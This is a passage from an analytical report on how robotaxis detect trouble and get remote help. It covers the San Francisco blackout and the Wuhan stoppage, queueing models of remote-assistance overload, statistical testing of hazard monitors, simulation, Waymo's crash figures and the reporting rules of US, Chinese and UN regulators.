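Markey's office criticised the overseas staff, partly because their signals take longer to arrive. The one-way delay is typically 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 milliseconds within the United States. The difference would matter for remote driving, but it matters much less for advice, because the ADS still does the braking and steering. A car moving at 25 mph travels only about 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, and most cars that need advice are slow or stationary, so a wait of several minutes for a free agent is a much bigger problem.

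The office points out that every company said its ADS would reject an unsafe suggestion, but federal crash investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The ADS was in control throughout, but it acted on the agent's mistake.

### A vehicle that misses the problem gets help late

Almost all of this help begins with a request. Waymo's agents don't watch cars between requests, and Tesla's staff connect to a car only when software assigns them one. In Atlanta, an agent reversed a Waymo out of a flooded car park only after the car had driven in. Waymo promised extra remote assistance in its June recall over construction zones, but that also depends on something first detecting that the car is in a construction zone.

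A call for help can also come from the operator's fleet monitoring, a rider or the police. Fleet monitoring could be the quickest of these. A server can compare a car's progress with its route, and a notification of this kind led Waymo to call the passenger whose car was circling a car park in Scottsdale. But some monitoring depends on the vehicle. Waymo's support staff contact riders when the onboard software detects an interrupted trip, so they may not call if the software doesn't detect a problem.

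Riders can report problems that software misses if they are awake and can get through. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to firefighters opening the door. The car that floated into Salado Creek was empty, so there was no rider to report the problem.

The police route is usually the slowest because it involves several people. A bystander calls 911, a dispatcher calls the company's hotline, and the company has to find the car and connect to it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes a failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem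 only after the mayor sent a text message.

### The San Francisco power cut

Six months later, on 20 December 2025, the same hotline had to handle a much larger emergency. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights.

Drivers in California must treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars follow this rule, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account on 30 January. The table combines the times in that account with the city's.

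| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff call Waymo about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
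| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue near a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city had sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area around Grant Avenue before dispatchers had to call. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

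Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total counts stops, about two per car on average, though some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

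Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, and that an agent's help may not always have been necessary. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark junction, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. But the count doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a 50-minute one. Waymo has not published the durations, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first withheld even the number of stops.

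The city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, including a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. They were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than usual. SFMTA acknowledges it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, but it also believes its staff were too busy to record every incident.

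Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city counts at least four. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved another 62.

Waymo waited almost an hour after the surge began before it suspended service. Its managers explained at a city hearing in March that they prefer to let riders finish their trips and that the power company had been too optimistic about when it would restore power, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Letting trips finish makes sense when a few cars are in trouble, but during a surge every extra minute of driving adds requests to a queue that staff can't clear. Suspending service also doesn't answer the requests of cars that have already stopped, which may be why the city's reports peaked afterwards.

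Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a blackout region so that cars inside it need fewer confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had improved its emergency staffing, but could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also described a new system for ranking problems by urgency.

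### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

The power cut affected so many cars partly because a queue for help can grow very quickly. Imagine 1,000 cars that each request help after five minutes' driving. A call takes one minute, so 20 staff can answer 20 calls a minute. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send

1,000 / (5 + 1) ≈ 167 requests a minute

which is more than eight times what the staff can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every

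1,000 / 20 = 50 minutes

Each car spends five of every 50 minutes driving, one on a call for help and 44 waiting. At any moment, about 880 cars are stopped in the queue, 20 are getting help and 100 are driving.

If each car instead needs help once every 120 minutes of driving, the fleet sends about eight requests a minute (1,000 / 121). About eight of the 20 staff are then busy, and almost no car has to wait. The table covers the cases in between.

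| Driving time between requests | Staff needed to keep up | Cars waiting with 20 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 9 | Almost none |
| 60 minutes | 17 | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 380 |
| 10 minutes | 91 | 780 |
| 5 minutes | 167 | 880 |

The tipping point is at 49 minutes. A fleet just above it appears to have enough staff, but a modest increase in requests leaves hundreds of cars standing. If the requests come at random and their rate suddenly rises to one per five minutes' driving, more than three-quarters of the cars will be stationary within ten minutes, so a manager who waits an hour to see whether the problem passes will act far too late.

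These figures are only an illustration. Waymo's staff serve several cities, most of its cars were outside the blackout, and many requests resolve on their own. An outsider would need the request rate and the average length of a call to model the real event, but Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret. The model also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on traffic, which would make things worse.

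In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggests that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests for help may be inadequate. An agent who answers requests strictly in order may start with a car that can't move because another Waymo is in front of it. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that an operator may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if its software treats each car separately. He wrote this just after the blackout and presented it as speculation, but it fits the photographs of Waymos queued behind one another.

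### The Wuhan stoppage

Having enough staff doesn't help if the cars can't reach them. This seems to have happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

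Police recorded no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis. The doors opened normally, but some passengers were reluctant to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

The passengers' experiences of calling for help varied a lot. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a rider whose screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the rider pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and told the rider to get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another rider who pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time. That rider reached someone only after more than 20 calls to the service's ordinary number. City News Service's *Baidu's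 Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when a reporter called, customer service said it knew of no widespread fault.

The cause is still uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported in July that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped at about the same time, and it matches what the agent told the first rider. But FintecDaily noted on 5 September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs.

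If the report is right, the fallback worked as intended and still produced a bad result. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street, but on a ring road it leaves the car stationary in fast traffic, and the failure of a shared server can stop a whole fleet at once. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months. By early August, Apollo Go's cars were back in some outlying districts of Wuhan.

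### Fewer requests, without more misses

The most effective way to relieve an overload is to reduce the number of requests. In the example above, doubling the staff from 20 to 40 would still leave 760 cars waiting, but if cars drove for 49 minutes between requests instead of five, the original 20 staff would clear the queue.

Better onboard judgement can gradually reduce how often cars ask for help. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and only about 6% in 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and going round them. This is a real improvement in one skill, but the smaller share doesn't show whether the total number of requests fell. A low average rate is also only partial protection, because a blackout can raise the rate for hundreds of cars at once.

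A car can also make fewer requests by ignoring its doubts. If Waymo removed its confirmation checks just to keep traffic moving, its cars could raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems, as a flood monitor could if it were made less sensitive.

The reply is that better information can remove the doubt itself. When a car's camera detects no lit lamp, the signal may be dead or glare may be hiding the light. Say such an image is 1,000 times likelier with a dead signal. On a normal day, when perhaps one signal in 1,000 is dead, the odds are about even, so a request is sensible. If 90% of the signals in a region are dead, the odds become

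9 × 1,000 = 9,000 to 1

and the car has little reason to ask. Marking a blackout region therefore reduces requests without lowering the standard of evidence.

This works only while the mark is accurate. Once power has returned to 90% of the signals, the odds that an apparently dark one is really dead fall to about 111 to 1. A car that still relies on the old mark is about 80 times more likely to be wrong than before, and might cross against a red light hidden by glare. Waymo needs to update the region as power returns, and to review some of the crossings its cars made without asking.

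Remote agents also make mistakes, as the school bus case shows, so requesting help is not always safer. On balance, the reply holds for blackouts, where one fact about the region can answer thousands of questions. It is much weaker for floods, because little can be inferred about the depth at one junction from the depth at another nearby.

### What a car should do when nobody answers

No operator can prevent every surge, so each vehicle also needs a rule for when help doesn't come. Aurora's rule is that if a specialist doesn't respond to a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck has to stay safe by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

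Waymo's rule for lost connections seems not to have covered slow answers from its agents. The company told Markey that its cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. On 20 December, the connection apparently worked but the agents were busy, so the cars kept waiting at the junctions. It would help to set a time limit after which the car treats a late answer like a lost connection. After a minute or so, the car could cross as at any four-way stop if its own sensors show that the way is clear, or leave the junction and park.

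Smith argues that a car which waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, might better fit Level 3 than Level 4. This criticism seems fair for the cars that waited at junctions.

China may soon make such a rule compulsory. A draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the ADS to choose a reasonable response on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A good local rule for Wuhan would have let a car with working sensors leave the ring road before parking, instead of stopping in its lane.

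Reserve staff can still help with the remaining requests, but they are expensive to keep for rare events. The fleet in the example needs nine people on a normal day and 167 in the surge. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are across its centres and can call in more people, transfer sessions or offer fewer cars. Offering fewer cars is the most dependable of these measures, since an operator can stop new trips faster than it can train agents. But if each car makes a request every five minutes, 20 staff can support only about 120 cars, so the operator would have to start reducing the number of cars early.

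### Letting firefighters and police move the car

When the remedies above fail, a firefighter beside the car may have no quick way to move it. In San Francisco, according to SFMTA, firefighters usually try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away.

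Each step takes people away from the emergency. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, said at the March hearing that the city's crews had become "default roadside assistance" for the robotaxis. Waymo accepted that this should not be the crews' job. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required operators to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even after firefighters get through.

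First responders could avoid the phone call if they could control the car directly. A company could give trained crews a secure key that lets them put the car in neutral or drive it a short distance. Waymo says it has already trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Thieves or vandals could get hold of such a key, so the car would need to limit its speed and record who used it. A firefighter would still have to walk to each car, which is impractical when dozens are blocking a city.

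San Francisco has asked the Public Utilities Commission to require joint exercises, data on where cars stop and for how long, and emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rules needed to address. The city has the better case, because its dispatchers had struggled to reach Waymo six months before the blackout and the company had not fixed the problem by December.

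A serious earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout. Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle one. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the phone network and block streets all at once. Cars would then have to clear the way for fire engines without advice from remote staff, and firefighters would need a way to move any stuck cars without a phone call.

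## Testing whether self-monitoring works

The best evidence that self-monitoring works comes from trials in which somebody knows that a hazard is present and records whether the ADS reports it in time. Officials need this evidence before they approve or reject a driverless service, so they can't wait for a real earthquake or flood to provide it. In a sound procedure, testers set limits for each kind of trouble, stage that trouble, break parts on purpose, replay old drives, run the monitor silently on the road, release it gradually and then watch for repeated problems. Driving many ordinary miles can't replace these steps, because most miles contain nothing for the monitor to find.

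### Setting the limits first

The official needs a list of the kinds of trouble the cars may meet. The company's own incidents are the obvious source, and recalls by other companies and complaints from fire crews will add cases the company hasn't met yet. For each kind of trouble, the official should write down a maximum miss rate and a maximum response time before the tests begin, because seeing the results first could easily influence what limits seem reasonable.

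The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the fleet meets the hazard. If the cars meet 500 impassable floods a year and an official will tolerate one car a year driving into one, the limit is 1/500, or 0.2%.

The response time depends on the road. If the sensors can first pick up the water at a distance d, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a has

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

to recognise the water and start braking. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared and a first view at 80 metres, that is

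(80 − 53) / 17.9 ≈ 1.5 seconds

The official also has to set a limit on false alarms and include harmless lookalikes in the tests, such as wet asphalt and shallow puddles, because otherwise a car that stops at every damp patch would pass.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a monitor goes through n independent trials without a miss. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

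(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. One miss in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the company would need about 174 more trials without another miss, or 474 in total. If it changes the software after the miss, it has to restart the count, preferably with new scenes, since engineers may have tuned the repair to the scene the car failed.

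The table applies the rule to five kinds of trouble. The limits are only examples, stricter where a miss could kill someone.

| Trouble | Maximum miss rate | Time allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under the car after a collision | 0.1% | Before the car moves again | 3,000 |
| Untraversable flood on a 40 mph road | 0.2% | 1.5 seconds | 1,500 |
| Closed freeway lane | 0.5% | Before the car crosses the cones | 600 |
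| Blocked camera | 1% | 2 seconds | 300 |
| Car stuck in a live lane | 5% | 2 minutes | 60 |

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Driving past the same flooded basin 300 times in one afternoon is closer to one trial than to 300. As a rough guide, if a team makes m passes at each site and the results at a site have a correlation of ρ, then n passes are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 passes at each of ten sites and a correlation of 0.5, 300 passes are worth about 19, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 15% instead of 1%.

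The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A monitor that passes in clear water at noon may still fail in muddy water at night.

### Staging hazards and breaking parts

Staging means putting a real car with real sensors in front of a real hazard on a closed site. Flood tests need a basin with adjustable depth and a road surface like that of the local streets, and they should be run in rain and darkness. Lane-closure tests need cones, signs, works lorries and dummies in high-visibility vests. The official should choose some of the layouts and keep them secret until the day of the test.

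This is time-consuming but possible. At ten minutes a run, 1,500 floods would take 250 hours, or about six working weeks, plus the time to move between enough different sites.

A good score on an anomaly benchmark doesn't count towards these trials, since nothing has to brake for a still image.

Engineers use a different method, fault injection, to test how the ADS handles internal faults. They disconnect a camera, freeze a program, delay messages by a fifth of a second or put an old steering command back into the queue, then check whether the ADS detects the fault and responds suitably. Such a test could have exposed the weakness behind TuSimple's 2022 crash.

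Engineers need to test faults in combination as well as one at a time. Cruise's car apparently dragged a pedestrian only because it got the location of the collision wrong and its map also had an error, so an engineer who injected either fault alone would have seen the car stop correctly. A list of 40 faults has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, which is too many to stage on a track. Engineers therefore need to try most of them in simulation and save the track for pairs in which one fault could hide or worsen the other.

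### Replaying old drives and running silently

Log replay feeds sensor data recorded on earlier drives into new software. It is inexpensive, and the data contain real sensor errors. After the San Antonio accident, for example, Waymo could replay the car's approach to the water and check at what point a new version raises an alarm.

A recording doesn't change in response to the new software, though. If the software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded images still show the car rolling forward, and from then on the data no longer match what the car would have sensed. Replay can therefore test when the monitor raises an alarm but not where the car would stop. The logs also mostly contain hazards that somebody noticed. An official should ask the company to set some recordings aside and not use them to develop the repair.

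Engineers can run the monitor on cars in normal service without letting it control them, which is often called shadow mode. The system logs every alarm, and engineers check whether the danger was real. This works well for measuring false alarms, since a fleet passes thousands of harmless wet patches, but a hazard the monitor misses leaves no log entry. To find misses, engineers have to look at footage from places where other evidence suggests trouble, such as a 911 call about flooding or a street where other drivers turned around.

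The bigger problem is that the hazards are rare. If a fleet meets one impassable flood every five million miles, it would have to drive 7.5 billion miles to meet 1,500 of them. At four million miles a week, that would take 36 years.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce 1,500 flood scenes overnight. The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, generates camera images and lidar data for scenes that may never have happened (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other traffic, or convert ordinary dashcam video into a scene as a Waymo car would sense it. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

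The model also addresses the main weakness of log replay, because it can take a recorded drive and generate what the sensors would have picked up if the car had followed a different route. According to Waymo, the World Model's output stays realistic even when the new route differs too much from the original for methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene to work.

Simulation is most useful for testing decisions, such as whether to stop after detecting water, the step that failed in San Antonio. A simulator could test that step without realistic water by feeding the planner a warning that deep water may be ahead and checking whether the car stops. Engineers could vary the speed, slope and estimated depth thousands of times. Waymo released the model about two months before the accident, but the accident is weak evidence against the model because the company has not disclosed whether it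 used flood scenes to test the rule for stopping.

### Whether generated water fools a sensor the way real water does

Sensing is much harder to simulate. Genie 3 learned from video, which contains no lidar data. Waymo then trained the model further to convert what it had learned into lidar data for Waymo's hardware. When the model simulates a scene unlike any the fleet has recorded, it therefore extrapolates the lidar data, partly from how such a scene looks to a camera.

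This probably works well for the elephant, which is large and rough, so its lidar returns depend mostly on its shape. Still water is harder to simulate because it leaves gaps and false points in a real scan. If the simulator draws the water as a flat surface that returns plenty of light, the monitor will find it easily and the test will be worthless. Waymo describes the output as realistic, but its announcement includes no figures comparing generated lidar returns from water with real ones.

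A test's usefulness also depends on the scene. A street full of floating furniture is an easy test because almost anything in the image indicates a flood. A dark 40 mph road under half a metre of water that looks like wet tarmac would be a harder and more useful test.

An official can ask for paired trials. The team drives a car up to a real flooded basin, generates the same scene in the simulator, and compares the share of missing lidar returns at each distance, the false points and the monitor's final answer. The real miss rate can't exceed

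simulated miss rate + rate at which the paired answers differ

If the answers agree in all 100 pairs, the 3/n rule puts the disagreement rate below 3%. A million simulated floods without a miss would then support a real miss rate of no more than about 3%. Lowering that bound much further would require more paired trials, because another million simulated floods would barely change it.

Engineers learn more from simulated failures than from simulated successes. If the car drives into simulated water, they have found a possible weakness that they can check on the track. Stopping at the water is evidence of how the car would behave on a real road only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

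### Release in stages, and quiet months

California already requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without a driver before they offer full service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that heavy trucks must complete up to 500,000 test miles, ten times the requirement for most robotaxi companies.

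Mileage is a reasonable test of ordinary driving, but it can miss rare hazards. If a flood turns up on average once every five million miles, a truck company has about a 90% chance of completing 500,000 miles without meeting one. When self-monitoring is being tested, each stage should therefore end after a set number of encounters with each hazard, including encounters arranged for the test. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that it completes "a thorough validation process" before it drives without a person in any new area. An official would want to know how many floods and closed lanes that process included.

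The 3/n rule also applies to time. If a failure hasn't recurred in T months, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/T per month. Waymo's freeway repair of June 2026 is a good example. In roughly six months of public freeway service before the repair, its cars had entered construction zones on three separate days, or about 0.5 days a month. Three quiet months followed. If the repair had done nothing at all, the chance of that would still have been

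e^(−0.5 × 3) ≈ 22%

The clean period supported an upper limit of 3/3, or one such day a month. That is twice the old rate, so the software might even have got worse. The entries resumed on 1 October.

This calculation treats every month as equal, although the amount of freeway driving and roadworks changed. Counting encounters with the hazard would be better. If the cars had encountered 600 closed lanes in those three months and stayed out of every one, that would have been strong evidence. If Waymo installs a flood repair just before a dry summer, the cars may not encounter any floods, in which case months without an incident provide no evidence that the repair works.

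If the failure recurs, the official should treat the company's claim about its miss rate as unproven and return the software to an earlier stage. A new repair supported by the same kind of evidence would deserve no more confidence than the last one.

### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

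| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

In the most serious category, Waymo had about three crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records. It includes crashes regardless of fault, and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police, but doesn't correct for underreporting in the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons less favorable to Waymo. Anyone can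 download the data and repeat the calculation.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and that Austin's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

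Results for a single city can be weak even when they look perfect. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.624 million miles in Atlanta, but the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of

3 / 8.624 ≈ 0.35 per million miles

which is above the human rate there of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67.098 million miles without one bring the limit down to about 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on city streets.

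### Why low crash rates don't measure self-monitoring

The comparison leaves out freeways, where cars entered the closed lanes. It also doesn't adjust for weather, although Waymo pauses its service in some storms. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones happened on wet roads, and nobody knows how many miles the cars drove on wet roads.

The hazards are also too rare to change the total much. Suppose again that the cars meet one impassable flood every five million miles, or about 54 in 271.3 million miles. If the monitor misses 20% of them, about 11 cars drive in. If one in ten of those incidents injures someone, floods add about one injury crash to a total of about 183. Doubling the miss rate would add one more. Chance alone moves a total of that size by about 14 either way, so the change would be hard to detect in the crash rate.

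Many failures cause no crash. In 2026, Waymo's recall reports listed 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones and no collisions. That is too few entries to show that driving into these areas is safe. Even if all 24 were independent, they would show only that the chance of a collision per entry was below 3/24, or 12.5%. They probably amount to fewer than 24 independent trials, because several cars often made the same mistake on the same day.

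Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that the IIHS study counts only collisions, and so ignores the danger when robotaxis pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Waymo partly answers this by noting that its figures include crashes in which someone hits a Waymo that has stopped unexpectedly. But the figures omit crashes without contact with the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits another car. They also omit the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

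### The reply that overall harm matters most

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, responded to the IIHS study in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argues that people have demanded perfection from autonomous vehicles while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year, and that data from millions of miles should outweigh a single viral video. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which modelled the choice between deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. It found that deploying early could prevent more harm.

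This is a good argument for letting Waymo run its service. A city that banned the cars because of a few flooded streets would probably have more injuries.

It is a weaker argument for approving each new thing the cars do. An official deciding whether to allow them on freeways or in storms needs evidence from those conditions, and an average over dry city streets provides very little. The low average also depends partly on keeping the cars away from situations they handle badly. A fleet can also grow faster than people learn about its rare failures. At ten times the mileage, the 11 flooded cars in the example would become 110, some with passengers inside.

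Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't make a deployment "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says its crash data can't settle whether its cars are safe enough, and leaves that question to its safety case.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for writing a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. The US standards body UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman helped to write it. It gives companies long lists of hazards and weaknesses to consider, requires independent assessment, and calls for companies to keep checking their claims after launch. It does not set a maximum miss rate or a minimum mileage.

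For floods, the top claim might be that a car will not enter water it can't cross. It would depend on separate claims that the sensors register the water, the software recognises it, the depth estimate errs on the safe side, and the car stops in time. The evidence for each would be staged trials, paired simulations and replayed logs. UL 4600 also calls for measurements that can reveal when a claim is wrong, such as the number of cars that enter floodwater. If the company claimed one miss in 500 encounters and two cars drive in during the first 50, it has to re-examine the argument.

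The company chooses which claims its safety case makes, so a well-organised case can still omit traffic breaks because nobody thought of them. It can also support a claim with a large number of simulated miles that contained few hard cases. An official should therefore ask how many times the cars faced each hazard, how many times they missed it, and how many of the trials were real rather than simulated.

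Waymo says it checks each new software release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operations, and has independent analysts examine the process. The public can't see the criteria for floods or closed lanes.

### What authorities ask for

The US government doesn't approve automated driving systems before they go into service. NHTSA relies on recalls and on its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, companies had to report even very minor contact. Since June 2025, the order has set a minimum level of property damage, closer to the threshold for reporting crashes by human drivers. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish it, as Waymo does. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to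 make companies report monthly mileage by location, and to improve the crash data enough that researchers don't have to read every account by hand.

California's new rules require much more. Besides the safety case, companies must report data on mileage, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the California DMV. Police can issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour.

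System-failure reports replace California's old disengagement reports, which counted how often test drivers took over or the software switched off. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV argues that the change avoids many reports about routine events and captures the ones that matter for safety. That is a fair criticism of the old counts, because a cautious driver who took over early made a company look worse. But the DMV's draft rules, *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8 Express Terms* (2025), define a system failure by what keeps the ADS from "reliably performing" the driving task. Under SAE International's version of this definition, the cause has to be a malfunction, so mistaking water for asphalt may not count as a system failure if every part of the car is working.

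California's freeway ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The state has apparently set no numerical standard for that demonstration. A few months of supervised driving without incident shouldn't be enough. A stronger demonstration would include several hundred varied closures and traffic breaks, some chosen by the department, with a published count of those the cars missed.

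Other authorities address fallback more directly, although none of the rules below sets a maximum miss rate for hazards such as floods.

| Authority | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| United Nations, Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request |
| United Nations, new global regulation | A safety case, audits, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service; the ADS must recognise the limits of its ODD and fall back safely |
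| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers; a licensed operator for vehicles with nobody ready to take over |
| China, draft national standard of 2026 | A reasonable response by the ADS itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails |

The British test is hard to apply to floods, where many competent drivers make the wrong choice. The 10-second rule is easier to test because an inspector can time it. But it covers only the response to a warning the car has already given, and a car that doesn't detect the problem never gives one.

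### Failures that nobody has to report

The failures most relevant to self-monitoring are often the ones that reporting rules miss.

| Event | Federal crash report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives through a closed lane and hits nothing | No | Only if police issue a notice or the DMV asks |
| Car fails to detect floodwater and gets across | No | Probably not |
| Car waits 20 minutes at a junction for remote help | No | Probably, as an immobilised vehicle |
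| Computer fails and the car parks safely | No | Yes, as a system failure |
| Car stops just short of a flood after braking hard | No | Possibly, as hard braking, without the reason |

Once a company decides that a failure is a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA, even if the failure caused no crash. The public learned about the closed lanes and the school buses through such filings. But the decision comes late, after the company has judged several incidents to be serious, and the filing may omit some of them, as Waymo's flood report did.

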